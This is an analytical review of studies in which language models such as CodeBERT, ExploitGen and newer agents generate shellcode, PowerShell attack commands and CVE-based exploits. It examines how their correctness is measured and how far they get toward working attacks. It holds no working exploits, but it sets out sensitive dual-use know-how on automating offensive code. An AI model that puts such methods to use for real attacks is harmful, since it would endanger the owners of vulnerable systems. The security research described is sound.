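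| CodeParrot | 21.76 | 27.67 | 20.99 | 54.39 | 34.16 |
| Average | 30.34 | 38.96 | 33.40 | 42.59 | 35.37 |

Every model scored higher with one relevant earlier intent than on vague intents alone, and CodeBERT gained 15 points. Adding a second earlier intent did not raise scores further on average. CodeBERT lost most of its gain, while CodeT5+ stayed about the same.

With irrelevant context, the average score was 12 points higher than in the test with missing details, mainly because the decoder-only models, CodeGen, CodeGPT and CodeParrot, improved by about 30 points each. The researchers concluded that unnecessary information did not harm the models, but CodeBERT fell by almost 16 points and CodeT5+ by almost 14. These had been the two best models on vague intents. The researchers suggest that decoder-only models give little weight to an unrelated sentence, which might explain why it did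 not harm them but not why their scores doubled.

A more likely explanation is that the tests used different intents. In the first test, the descriptions lacked details on purpose. In the irrelevant-context tests, the sentence to translate could often stand by itself, as in "Jump short to switch", so the task may have been easier. The models also had more training data, with 1,293 pairs for one irrelevant intent against 770 for the vague intents. The gain from relevant context is doubtful for the same reasons, though less so, since that test also used different intents and a larger training set. Isolating the effect of context would have required testing the same intents with and without the added sentences.

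## How often was the generated code correct?

In the main tests of 2021 and 2022, CodeBERT turned between 62% and 93% of English descriptions into code that did what was described. Far fewer whole programs were free of mistakes, with one in twenty in the first study and about half in the second.

Both figures come from people who read and judged the output. A snippet is syntactically correct if it obeys the grammar of its programming language, and semantically correct if it does what its intent describes. For example, if the intent is to transfer the contents of the `ebx` register into the `eax` register, the snippet `mov ebx, eax` is syntactically correct but semantically wrong, because it copies in the opposite direction. Semantic correctness is usually higher than exact match, since different snippets can do the same thing.

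### The 2021 test

The test set in *EVIL* consisted of 20 Python programs that disguise shellcode, averaging 23 lines, and 20 assembly programs that restore it, averaging 26. Earlier research on code generation had mostly drawn test lines at random, but Liguori and colleagues kept each program's lines together so they could judge whole programs as well as single lines. They also made sure that no pair of description and code in the test set had appeared in training.

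A single-line snippet was graded as wrong if it had one wrong token. Multi-line snippets could earn partial credit, so four correct instructions out of five scored 0.8. The table gives the results and those of the 2022 study in per cent. Both models used placeholders.

| Test | Model | Syntactically correct | Semantically correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EVIL*, Python | Seq2Seq | 88.53 | 50.13 |
| *EVIL*, Python | CodeBERT | 93.60 | 67.73 |
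| *EVIL*, assembly | Seq2Seq | 90.16 | 56.36 |
| *EVIL*, assembly | CodeBERT | 87.05 | 61.90 |
| 2022 study, assembly | Seq2Seq | 96.58 | 85.40 |
| 2022 study, assembly | CodeBERT | 97.20 | 93.16 |

CodeBERT's lead in semantic correctness is statistically significant in all three tests, but Seq2Seq's small lead in syntactic correctness on the *EVIL* assembly test is not significant.

The results for whole programs were much worse. Every line was syntactically correct in 12 of CodeBERT's Python programs and six of its assembly programs, but only half of those programs compiled and ran. A line can be valid by itself and still break the program. For example, an assembly program won't compile if one line jumps to a label that no other line defines. Only one Python program and one assembly program were entirely semantically correct. Liguori and colleagues called this "a promising first research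 step".

In the average program, about 76% of lines were semantically correct in Python and 81% in assembly, somewhat better than the snippet scores suggest. The likely reason is that programs repeat some lines, and the repeated lines are probably the common, easy ones. The 20 Python programs have about 468 lines in total, but the snippet test has only 375 pairs, all different, so the other lines must be repeats.

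### Why the 2022 study scored so much higher

A year later, Liguori and colleagues tested CodeBERT on 30 complete shellcodes. It got 93.16% of the snippets right, 31 percentage points more than on the assembly in *EVIL*. Of the 30 programs, 16 had no errors and 21 compiled and ran, so at least five ran despite containing a mistake.

The two studies used the same network and trained it in much the same way. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap either, because the model in *EVIL* had 3,105 assembly pairs and the other had about 2,560. The grading also favoured *EVIL*, since the 2022 study gave no partial credit for multi-line snippets.

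Overlap between the training and test data could have inflated the later score. Liguori and colleagues state in *EVIL* that they kept test pairs out of training. They don't say so in the 2022 study, but 3,184 of the 3,200 intents in its dataset are distinct, so the model could have memorised the answers to very few test sentences.

The parser that inserts the placeholders may account for some of the difference. The two studies were about 21 points apart on exact match without placeholders and about 44 points apart with them. The group had rebuilt the parser for the 2022 study, and the new version may have been better at recognising register names. However, a separate parser by Yang and colleagues also added only about a point on the *EVIL* assembly test with placeholders on both sides, so placeholders seem to help little on those programs, whichever parser inserts them.

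The test programs are the most likely explanation. The restoring programs in *EVIL* are full of comparisons and jumps to labels that one programmer made up. Liguori and colleagues chose the 30 shellcodes of the 2022 study to vary in type of attack, programmer and length, but shellcodes with different purposes still share many stock steps, such as pushing a value onto the stack or calling the operating system. The percentages in the study imply a test set of 322 snippets, while the 30 programs have 808 lines. Even allowing for multi-line snippets, more than a third of the lines must be repeats.

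Two later tests also suggest that 93% was unusually high. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) divided the *EVIL* data differently and found 53% of assembly snippets and 59% of Python snippets semantically correct, apparently for Seq2Seq and CodeBERT combined. In the rewording study by Improta and colleagues, CodeBERT scored 69% on unaltered intents. They drew their test pairs at random, which should make a test easier because lines from the same program can end up in both training and test data, but they also trained the model for far fewer rounds, which may have lowered its score. For assembly that does not closely resemble the training examples, 60% to 70% is probably a better estimate of CodeBERT's accuracy than 93%.

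### How much ExploitGen improved on CodeBERT

Yang and colleagues tested ExploitGen on the same 40 programs as *EVIL* and compared it with six other models. They used placeholders with all six, so the comparison is fairly even. The scores are exact-match percentages.

| Model | Python | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 37.33 | 32.46 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 41.07 | 38.36 |
| CodeGPT | 48.80 | 48.52 |
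| DualSC | 53.87 | 50.49 |
| CodeBERT | 59.47 | 51.80 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 62.67 | 61.31 |
| ExploitGen | 70.93 | 66.89 |

ExploitGen reproduced 43 more of the 375 Python snippets than CodeBERT did, and 46 more of the 305 assembly snippets. In one Python example, the task was to set the variable z to "bitwise not x", which means flipping every bit of x. ExploitGen correctly wrote `z = ~x`. The other six models got it wrong, and CodeBERT's answer included the number 10, which wasn't in the description.

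The model closest to ExploitGen was CodeGPT-adapted, the version of CodeGPT that started from a general English model. It was only 17 snippets behind on assembly. Yang and colleagues describe all of ExploitGen's leads as statistically significant, but they give a p-value of 0.05 for this one, which is exactly the threshold. ExploitGen's advantage also depended on length. On a measure of partial overlap with the reference code, it beat CodeBERT and the Transformer when the Python intent or the code was shorter than about 40 tokens, and the assembly results were similar. Most snippets in the data are much shorter than that, but the longest ones accomplish the most for each sentence of description.

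Three postgraduate students then judged the output of ExploitGen and CodeBERT without knowing which model had generated each snippet, and settled disagreements by majority vote. From their judgements, Yang and colleagues concluded that ExploitGen was accurate on individual lines but that there was "still much room for improvement" on whole programs.

### From single lines to whole programs

Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap between lines and programs. If each line is correct with probability p, and a mistake in one line makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, then a program of n lines has no errors with probability pⁿ. In the 2022 study, an average of about 96% of a program's lines were correct, and the average program had 27 lines:

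0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33

So a model that gets 24 lines out of 25 right would still spoil two programs out of three. The probability rises steeply as p approaches 1:

| Share of lines correct | Chance that a 27-line program has no errors |
|---|---|
| 81% (assembly programs in *EVIL*) | 0.3% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 96% (programs in the 2022 study) | 33% |
| 99% | 76% |
| 99.6% | 90% |

When per-line accuracy is low, even a large improvement in it adds few fully correct programs. Exact match understates how much of ExploitGen's code was correct, but even if its true accuracy was 80% per line, a 26-line program would be fully correct only about once in 330 attempts. By contrast, raising per-line accuracy from 96% to 99% would more than double the number of fully correct programs.

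The 2022 study did better than the formula predicts, with 16 clean programs out of 30, or 53%. One possible reason is that the programs differ in length and short ones have better odds. But applying the formula to each program's actual length gives only about 11 clean programs. The mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the programs, and the study's program-by-program results show that they were:

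| Wrong lines in the program | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 3 |

The 30 programs had 34 wrong lines, and 22 of these were in just five programs.

Much of this clustering may come from the way the study counted mistakes. If one line of a multi-line snippet was wrong, Liguori and colleagues marked every line in that snippet as wrong. A sentence that occurs twice in a program can also produce the same mistake twice. The snippet scores imply only 22 wrong snippets in the whole test. If 22 separate mistakes were spread at random over the 30 programs, with longer programs more likely to get one, about 15 programs would have no mistakes, which is very close to the actual 16. The counting rule for multi-line snippets can't explain all of the clustering, because one 59-line program had seven wrong lines and no multi-line snippets.

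The three longest programs, with 55, 59 and 61 lines, all contained errors. Among the rest, the faulty programs were only slightly longer than the correct ones, averaging 26 lines compared with 22, and one correct program had 40 lines.

Some later studies have asked models for complete exploits and run them against a target. *PentestEval* (2025) gave general-purpose language models an explicit description of a weakness. On average, 69% of the exploits they wrote were syntactically correct, and the best model scored 0.44 for achieving the intended effect. These scores are lower than CodeBERT's for single lines, but writing a complete exploit is much harder, and far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Syntactic correctness alone is a poor measure of progress. The fine-tuned models in *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* wrote PowerShell without parsing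 errors 90% of the time, but CodeBERT had already reached 93.60% on Python in 2021.

### What kinds of mistakes the models made

In the 2022 study, Liguori and colleagues sorted the mistakes into three groups. In one, the model chose a wrong instruction, label, separator or operand (a register or value that an instruction works on). For example, it once left out the line break between two instructions, so they ran together and the program would not compile. In another case, it defined a routine when it should have called one.

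In another group of errors, the operands are in the wrong order or refer to memory incorrectly. In assembly, square brackets around a register refer to the memory location it points to rather than to the register's own contents. In one snippet, the model put the brackets around the wrong register.

The remaining mistakes began with the parser. Sometimes it missed a name, which could leave a placeholder such as "var3" in the finished code. It could also damage a value. The intent "Move 2001Q into cx" should have become `mov cx, 2001Q`, where the Q marks the number as octal (base 8), but the model's output left out the Q. The instruction still compiles, but it copies 2001 into the register instead of 1025.

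The Python mistakes in *EVIL* were often structural. The model dropped parentheses that determined the order of a calculation, and in one long sentence that used the word "bitwise" several times, it treated the word as a variable name. When an assembly description was long, the model could miss a step. From a sentence describing a five-instruction routine, it produced four instructions correctly and left out a subtraction.

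Yang and colleagues found four kinds of semantic error in ExploitGen's output: wrong positions in a list, unrestored placeholders, wrong variable names and wrong values. The example of a wrong variable name comes from a long Python intent that CodeBERT had translated perfectly in *EVIL*. ExploitGen got the whole calculation right but stored the result in a variable called `temp` instead of the one the user had named.

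Two of their four examples are doubtful. In the one about a wrong value, the reference code writes a special character in octal and ExploitGen writes it in hexadecimal (base 16), so the two lines do the same thing. The one about a wrong position is the earlier case of the "second element" of a list, where the original programmer used index 2 and ExploitGen used index 1. Python counts from zero, so index 1 is the second element. If the reviewers marked other correct snippets as wrong in this way, the model was slightly better than they judged it to be.

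### Who could fix the mistakes

In the 2022 study, Liguori and colleagues repeat their claim from *EVIL* that a programmer can easily correct most of these mistakes. The results support this for someone who reads assembly well. Six of the 14 faulty programs had only one wrong line, so 22 of the 30 programs needed at most one correction. The programs in *EVIL* would have taken more work because they averaged five or six wrong lines each.

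A wrong line is easy to fix once the user finds it, but a compiler reports only syntactic errors. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, 72% of the semantically wrong assembly snippets and 79% of the wrong Python snippets were syntactically correct. The 2022 scores imply that 13 of the 22 wrong snippets were also syntactically correct. To find these mistakes, the user has to know what each line does and compare that with the line's description. That takes much of the knowledge needed to write the line, so the models would mainly have saved time for people who could already write shellcode, whether penetration testers or criminals.

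Liguori and colleagues write that their goal is "full automation", which would no longer rely on the user's skill. In both studies, they propose a further step to find and correct faulty lines, and in the 2022 study they suggest using a compiler to detect the syntactic errors. This would help beginners with code that doesn't compile, but a compiler would still accept `mov ebx, eax` when the user had asked for the opposite.

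## Does correct code amount to a working attack?

Correct code is not enough for a working attack. Shellcode also has to get into the target through a vulnerability and run as intended there, and none of the CodeBERT studies described here tested that. The closest test was the 2024 study of PowerShell commands, but it used other models and assumed the attacker had already broken in.

### Five levels of evidence

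Researchers can test generated code at five levels:

1. It resembles the reference code.
2. It compiles, or at least obeys the grammar of its language.
3. It does what its intent says.
4. The whole program runs on the right kind of machine.
5. It succeeds against a vulnerable target.

Each level is usually harder to reach than the one before, but the order is not strict. Running a program tests whether its lines work together, which checking them one at a time does not. But a program can run despite a mistake, as at least five of CodeBERT's programs did in the 2022 shellcode study.

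Only code at the fifth level is a working exploit. AEG's exploits reached that level in 2011, but the CodeBERT studies stopped at a lower level. Liguori and colleagues compiled and ran whole programs for *EVIL* and the 2022 study, but they report no attempt to use any of them against vulnerable software.

In *ExploitGen*, Yang and colleagues say that they did not consider whether their system's output would be a valid attack. They explain that they were concerned with single lines, and that most of the programs the original exploits attacked have since been fixed, which left too few flawed programs to test on. The first reason is fair for single lines, which cannot attack anything on their own, but they also had reviewers judge 40 whole programs. The second reason is weaker, because Brumley and colleagues had tested their exploits on old, unpatched versions in 2008. Still, the 40 programs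 only disguise or restore shellcode, so a full test would also have needed a way to get them into a target through a flaw, which ExploitGen does not supply.

A snippet can be correct and still useless in an attack. For example, `mov eax, 0` clears the `eax` register, but its machine code contains zero bytes, which can cut an input short. A reviewer who checks only whether the snippet clears the register would mark it as correct.

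Later work from Naples used better tests, but none reached the fifth level. In *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts*, Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues (2023) simulated what generated snippets would do. The PowerShell study ran generated commands on a Windows system. The table shows the strongest test in each study.

| Study | Strongest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
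| *EVIL* | Whole programs run | 9 of 40 ran |
| 2022 shellcode study | Whole programs run | 21 of 30 ran |
| *ExploitGen* | Code does what the intent says | Accurate on lines, much less so on whole programs |
| *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* | Code does what the intent says | 53% of assembly snippets, 59% of Python snippets |
| Rewording study by Improta and colleagues | Code does what the intent says | 69% of CodeBERT's snippets on unaltered intents |
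| Cotroneo and colleagues | Code does what the intent says | 71% of snippets, averaged over five models |
| PowerShell study | Commands run, and their effects resemble the reference's | About 88% on a score for shared system events |

### Why similar text can be wrong code

Many of the published scores measure only resemblance to the reference. For example, `jz label` ("jump if zero") and `je label` ("jump if equal") are two names for the same operation, because the processor compares two values by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is zero. If the reference has `jz label` and the model writes `je label`, exact match counts the answer as wrong. `jne label` differs from `je label` by only one letter, but it does the opposite and jumps if the values are not equal.

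Scores that give partial credit have the same trouble. Edit distance counts how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other. The researchers convert it to a scale on which 1 means identical. These two examples come from Cotroneo and colleagues:

| Intent | Reference | Generated code | Correct? | BLEU-4 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy `eax` into `edx` | `mov edx, eax` | `push eax`, then `pop edx` | Yes | 0.11 | 0.31 |
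| Clear `edx` and put 5 in its lowest byte | `xor edx, edx`, then `mov dl, 5` | `xor edx, edx`, then `mov bl, 5` | No | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The correct answer scores badly because it uses a different method, through the stack, while the wrong one scores well despite putting the 5 in a different register (`bl` is the lowest byte of `ebx`).

### Which scores agree with human judges

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Liguori and colleagues compared 23 automatic scores with human judgement. They trained Seq2Seq and CodeBERT on the *EVIL* data. Several of the researchers then checked each generated snippet against its intent and discussed their disagreements.

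The automatic scores varied widely for the same code. Reviewers judged 53% of the assembly snippets correct, while the automatic scores ranged from 17% to 87%. For Python, reviewers judged 59% correct, and the scores ranged from 5% to 91%. Researchers could therefore make the same model look very weak or very strong through their choice of score.

A score can also be right on average but wrong about individual snippets. ROUGE-2, which measures shared two-word sequences, averaged 53% on assembly, matching the reviewers' figure. But its scores were too low for correct snippets (74% on average) and too high for wrong ones (28%), and these errors cancelled out.

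For this reason, Liguori and colleagues also calculated how closely each score followed the reviewers' verdicts from snippet to snippet. They used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if there is no linear relationship. These are the results for five of the scores:

| Score | Assembly, Seq2Seq | Assembly, CodeBERT | Python, Seq2Seq | Python, CodeBERT |
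|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Edit distance | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Whether the code compiles | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Exact match agreed best with the reviewers on assembly, and edit distance agreed best on Python. Assembly has few instructions and a rigid format, so correct answers often match the reference exactly, while Python offers more ways to write the same thing. Exact match never accepted a snippet that the reviewers judged wrong, but it rejected 21% of the correct assembly snippets and 57% of the correct Python ones. The exact-match figures for these models are therefore best read as minimums, especially for Python.

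BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 did badly because they look for shared sequences of up to four words, and many snippets are shorter than that. ROUGE-4 gave a score of zero to `add eax, ebx` even though it was a perfect copy of the reference. BLEU-4 is one of the main scores in both *EVIL* and *ExploitGen*, so the large gains in it there, such as the jump from placeholder substitution on assembly, are weak evidence that more of the code was correct. (*EVIL* calculated BLEU-4 over the whole test set instead of snippet by snippet, so the correlations may not carry over exactly.)

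The ranking of the scores is not settled either. On a larger assembly dataset with five models, Cotroneo and colleagues found average correlations of 0.69 for edit distance, 0.59 for exact match and 0.56 for BLEU-4. Edit distance did better than exact match there, and BLEU-4 did much better than it had on the smaller dataset.

The human reviewers could also miss errors, because they looked at each snippet by itself. In one Python example, the reference began a loop with `for byte in encoder:` and the model wrote `for bytes in encoder:`. The reviewers reasonably accepted this, since the name of a loop variable makes no difference to that line. But if the next line used the name `byte`, the program would probably fail.

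### Comparing what two snippets do

To replace manual checking, Cotroneo and colleagues built ACCA (Assembly Code Correctness Assessment), a program that compares the effects of two snippets instead of their text. Suppose s is the state of the processor and memory before the code runs, R(s) is the state after the reference snippet and G(s) the state after the generated one. The snippets are equivalent if

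R(s) = G(s) for every possible starting state s.

Nobody could check this by running the code, since a single 32-bit register can hold about 4.3 billion values. ACCA therefore runs the code on unknowns, using symbolic execution as AEG did. It works in four steps:

1. If the two snippets are identical, ACCA marks the generated one as correct and stops.
2. Otherwise, it adds the few lines that turn each snippet into a complete program and tries to assemble it. A snippet may jump to a label that another part of the program defines, so ACCA adds a dummy label where one is missing. If the generated code still does not assemble, it is wrong.
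3. ACCA simulates both programs from the same unknown starting state and follows every branch.
4. It compares the final states on all the branches, including the registers, the stack, the conditions that lead to each branch, and the flags (single bits that record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero).

In the example with the misplaced 5, let `edx` start with the unknown value d and `ebx` with the unknown value b:

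| Code | `edx` at the end | `ebx` at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | b |
| Generated | 0 | b with its lowest byte changed to 5 |

The final states differ, so ACCA marks the generated code as wrong, however similar the text. `jz label` and `je label` both jump if the zero flag is set and carry on if it is not, so their final states match.

Cotroneo and colleagues tested ACCA on 2,950 snippets, 590 from each of five models. They had trained four of the models, including CodeBERT, on shellcode. The fifth was ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time. Three people with expertise in assembly and security also judged every snippet. ACCA's verdicts matched theirs on 93% of the snippets on average, and on at least 90% for each model. Its correlation with their judgement was 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the best text score. ChatGPT 3.5 did poorly as a judge, with a correlation of 0.64 when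 it compared the code with the reference and only 0.34 when it had the English description instead.

ACCA was stricter than the human judges, accepting 65% of the snippets to their 71%. In about 99% of the disagreements, ACCA had rejected code that the judges considered correct. In one case, the intent was to save the contents of `eax` in `esi`. The reference was `mov esi, eax`, but the model wrote `xchg esi, eax`, which swaps the two registers. The judges accepted the swap because `esi` ends up with the right value, while ACCA rejected it because `eax` also changes. Cotroneo and colleagues count this as an error by ACCA, and they are right if the description is considered alone. In a whole program, though, ACCA's rejection could be more useful, because a later line may need the old value of `eax`.

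Some of ACCA's strictness is less helpful. `add eax, 1` and `inc eax` both increase `eax` by 1, but only `add` updates the carry flag, which records whether a result was too large for the register. ACCA treats them as different even if no later code checks that flag. It also rejects code that is still running after 100 simulated steps, but this affected only 16 snippets. In rare cases, ACCA made the opposite error and accepted code that might fail in a whole program. One generated snippet lacked the label specified in its intent. A label does not change the state of the processor, so the final states matched, but any jump to that label would have no target.

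ACCA checks code much faster than people do. Cotroneo and colleagues report an average of about 0.17 seconds per snippet in their summary, which fits the results for the four models they had trained. Their detailed results give 0.20 seconds when ChatGPT's output is included. These averages include identical snippets, which take almost no time. When ACCA had to simulate the code, it took 0.43 seconds on average. The human judges needed about 20 seconds per snippet. At those rates, checking all 2,950 snippets would take one person more than 16 hours and ACCA about 10 minutes.

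ACCA needs a reference snippet, so researchers can use it to test a model, but someone who has only an English description can't use it to check the output. Cotroneo and colleagues stress that ACCA does not assess security. It tests whether code does the same thing as the reference and uses no information about the program an attacker would target. They write that all earlier work in this field relied on text scores or manual review.

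### Running generated PowerShell commands

Liguori and colleagues presented *The Power of Words* at a USENIX conference on offensive security in August 2024. It differs from the shellcode studies in its test and in the kind of code it covers, which is PowerShell. Attackers often use PowerShell after breaking into a Windows machine, for example to steal passwords or move to other machines, because they can do a great deal with it without installing a program that security software might notice.

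Liguori and colleagues collected 1,127 commands, mostly from public tools that security teams use to imitate attackers. They paired each command with an English description, writing one where none existed and adding detail where the existing one was too vague. The commands cover 12 of the 14 categories in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers used 80% of the pairs to train the models, 10% to adjust them and 10% to test them. The published percentages imply a test set of 113 commands.

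Before fine-tuning, the three models, CodeT5+, CodeGPT and CodeGen, had BLEU-4 scores between 0.04% and 0.23%, partly because they tended to write Python. After fine-tuning, CodeGPT had the best score, 21.71%. That is still low, but the study of automatic scores found that BLEU-4 is a bad guide to whether code is correct.

Tests of the code itself gave much better results. A standard PowerShell checker found no syntax errors in 91% of CodeT5+'s commands and 98% of those from CodeGPT and CodeGen. CodeGPT and CodeGen did slightly better than the reference commands, 2.65% of which had syntax errors, some because they contained blanks for the user to fill in. The checker also gave warnings for 30% to 36% of the generated commands, but it gave them for 39% of the reference commands, so the warnings don't suggest that the models wrote worse code.

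Next, the researchers ran the commands on a virtual machine, a simulated Windows 10 computer that they could restore to a clean state after each run. Monitoring software recorded what each command did to files, network connections and the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings. The researchers ran the generated command and its reference several times each, discarded events that did not recur, and compared the rest. They calculated two averages over all the commands:

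precision = average of (shared events ÷ events from the generated command)

recall = average of (shared events ÷ events from the reference command)

Suppose a reference command causes five events and the generated one causes four, all of which are among the five. Precision is then 100% and recall 80%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 89%. The actual results were close to this example:

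| Model | No syntax errors (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 91.15 | 97.26 | 80.94 | 88.35 |
| CodeGPT | 98.23 | 91.86 | 85.23 | 88.42 |
| CodeGen | 98.23 | 96.94 | 80.97 | 88.24 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 95.58 | not given | not given | 82.92 |

The generated commands thus rarely did anything extra, but they missed up to a fifth of what the references did. This is better evidence than any text score because it comes from the commands' effects on a real operating system. But the averages aren't a success rate, because they don't show how many commands did everything they should have. A command that causes four of the right five events may have missed the one essential to the attack. Liguori and colleagues also give no score for pairs of unrelated commands, so it is hard to know how much of the 88% comes from events that almost any PowerShell command would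 cause.

The test conditions also favoured the models. The researchers turned off Windows' built-in defences and installed the attack tools that many of the commands rely on. They justify this by assuming that the attacker has already entered the machine and dealt with part of its security, as happens in advanced attacks. This is a sensible way to test the commands, but it leaves out the vulnerability and the break-in, so the study reaches the fourth level and not the fifth.

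Liguori and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuned models outperformed ChatGPT 3.5 on every measure, but their own results show ChatGPT 3.5 doing better than CodeT5+ on syntax. ChatGPT 3.5 had no special training for the task, only an instruction with an example. Its BLEU-4 score was 7.45%, about a third of CodeGPT's, but its F1 score for system events was only about 5 points lower. Much of the fine-tuned models' advantage in the text scores may therefore have come from learning how the commands in this collection are usually written. In the ACCA study, human judges accepted 73% of ChatGPT 3.5's assembly snippets, compared with 78% of CodeBERT's. A general-purpose chatbot could come close to models trained specifically for this kind of code even before today's much stronger models.

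## What can newer models do that CodeBERT could not?

Newer models can turn a description of a vulnerability into a working exploit, whereas CodeBERT needed a description of each line of code. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model of that name had scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. This test uses 898 real vulnerabilities, and the model succeeds only if it gets the target to run unauthorized code.

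### From describing lines to describing a flaw

The description often comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public record that gives each known vulnerability a number and a short entry. The entry typically names the software and the kind of flaw. In the earlier example of a program with room for a twenty-letter name, it might state only that the program does not check the name's length. A newer model has to work out the rest of the attack itself.

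A newer model usually generates exploit code as an agent, which means that software around the model lets it run commands and read the results. The agent writes code, runs it on a copy of the target and revises it based on the result. It can often tell from a failed run that something is wrong, without a user having to read the code.

An agent can also try again from the beginning. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

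1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 92%. Repeated attempts are only useful if someone can tell which one worked. This is often easy for exploits. For example, a successful one might read a file that the attacker has no permission to open.

### GPT-4 with and without the CVE entry

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports an early test of this approach on real software, now mainly of historical interest. Fang, Bindu and colleagues built agents from ten language models and tested them on 15 known vulnerabilities, 14 from CVE entries and one from an academic paper. Most were in websites and web applications. The researchers ran the software in isolation and checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

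| GPT-4's result | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right vulnerability | not applicable | 5 of 15 |
| Exploited it in at least one of five tries | 13 of 15 (87%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The other nine models exploited none of the vulnerabilities, even with the description. GPT-4's average success rate per try was 40%, which implies 30 successful runs out of 75. It failed every time on two vulnerabilities. One was in a web application that it could not navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, while GPT-4's instructions were in English, and this mismatch may have caused the failure.

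GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended, so it was not simply recalling old exploits. However, it could search the web and may have found more there than the CVE entry contained. Fang and colleagues write that without the description GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 recent vulnerabilities, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, although five out of nine would.

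Fang and colleagues conclude from the gap between 87% and 7% that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but the description probably helped GPT-4 with both. Without it, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability five times but exploited only one of the five. At the success rate it had with descriptions, it would have exploited about four. The description perhaps supplied useful details or left more of the model's limited working memory for the exploit. Five cases are too few to be sure that it helped with the attack itself, but in 2024 a public CVE entry evidently gave an attacker with such an agent a great deal of help.

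The researchers also estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert. For the human figure, they assumed, but did not measure, that an expert needs half an hour per vulnerability. Half an hour may be reasonable for simple website flaws, but it is far below the median of 22 days that Ablon and Bogart found for developing fully functioning exploits.

### Training a small model on CVE entries

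The closest successor to the CodeBERT work is *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, by Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco and Michigan State University, which appeared in June 2026. They also fine-tuned a fairly small model on pairs of descriptions and code, but each pair matched a description of a vulnerability with a complete exploit.

The training set covers about 4,500 of the more than 337,000 vulnerabilities in the CVE system. The exploits come from a public database, and a stronger model rewrote them to be clearer. Almost 19% of the vulnerabilities let an attacker insert commands into a database query, and another 18% involve misusing memory.

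The test set has 68 other vulnerabilities. Of these, 46 allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on the target from another machine. The other 22 allow path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

Chen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, to compare each generated exploit with a published one and score it out of 26. They did not run any of the exploits, so by the five levels of evidence used earlier for CodeBERT, the score is still a judgement about the text of the code. It may be a better measure than BLEU-4, but it cannot show that an exploit works.

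Of the 17 existing models first tested on the remote-code-execution vulnerabilities, OpenAI's o3 had the best average score, 16.96, and GPT-5.2 came second with 16.12. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it was also the judge. GPT-5 scored only 4.10, less than some very small models. It had refused more than 82% of requests for exploits in early tests, so its low score probably has more to do with reluctance than with ability, even though the published scores are meant to leave out refusals.

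The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters. The results were mixed:

| Type of vulnerability | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (46) | 6.58 | 9.38 |
| Path traversal (22) | 13.53 | 10.18 |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of over 42.5% in exploit quality, but that figure covers only remote code execution. If all 68 vulnerabilities count equally, the average rises only from about 8.8 to 9.6, or 9%. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training helped with remote code execution because it depends more on reasoning, and hurt path traversal because it depends more on memorised patterns.

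The fine-tuned model's largest gain in remote code execution, 0.87 points, was for avoiding destructive side effects. Its accuracy in targeting the vulnerability rose from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5, and even o3 scored only 2.99. The fine-tuned model wrote tidier and safer demonstrations, but most of them probably still missed the flaw.

### Triggering a vulnerability

Other researchers do run the code, but they differ in what they count as success. The easier standard is to trigger the vulnerability, usually by making the target crash. Many recent papers call an input that does this a proof of concept, even if it gives an attacker no control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that such an input shows that an attacker can reach the flaw, but not that the flaw is useful for an attack.

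*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) applies the easier standard to very difficult software. It contains 344 vulnerabilities, of which 137 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and 207 are in the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. An agent gets the source code, the names of the relevant files, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect, but not the CVE text. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw. A language model uses the evidence, including runs on repaired versions of the software, to decide whether the crash came from the right flaw.

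| Model | Solved, out of 344 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 134 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 30.8% |
| GLM-5 | 13 | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 2.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 0.6% |

The last three are open-weight models, which were far behind at this point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 tasks but solved about 73% of those it finished. It probably finished the easier tasks, so that figure likely overstates its ability, but the time limit clearly affected its rank.

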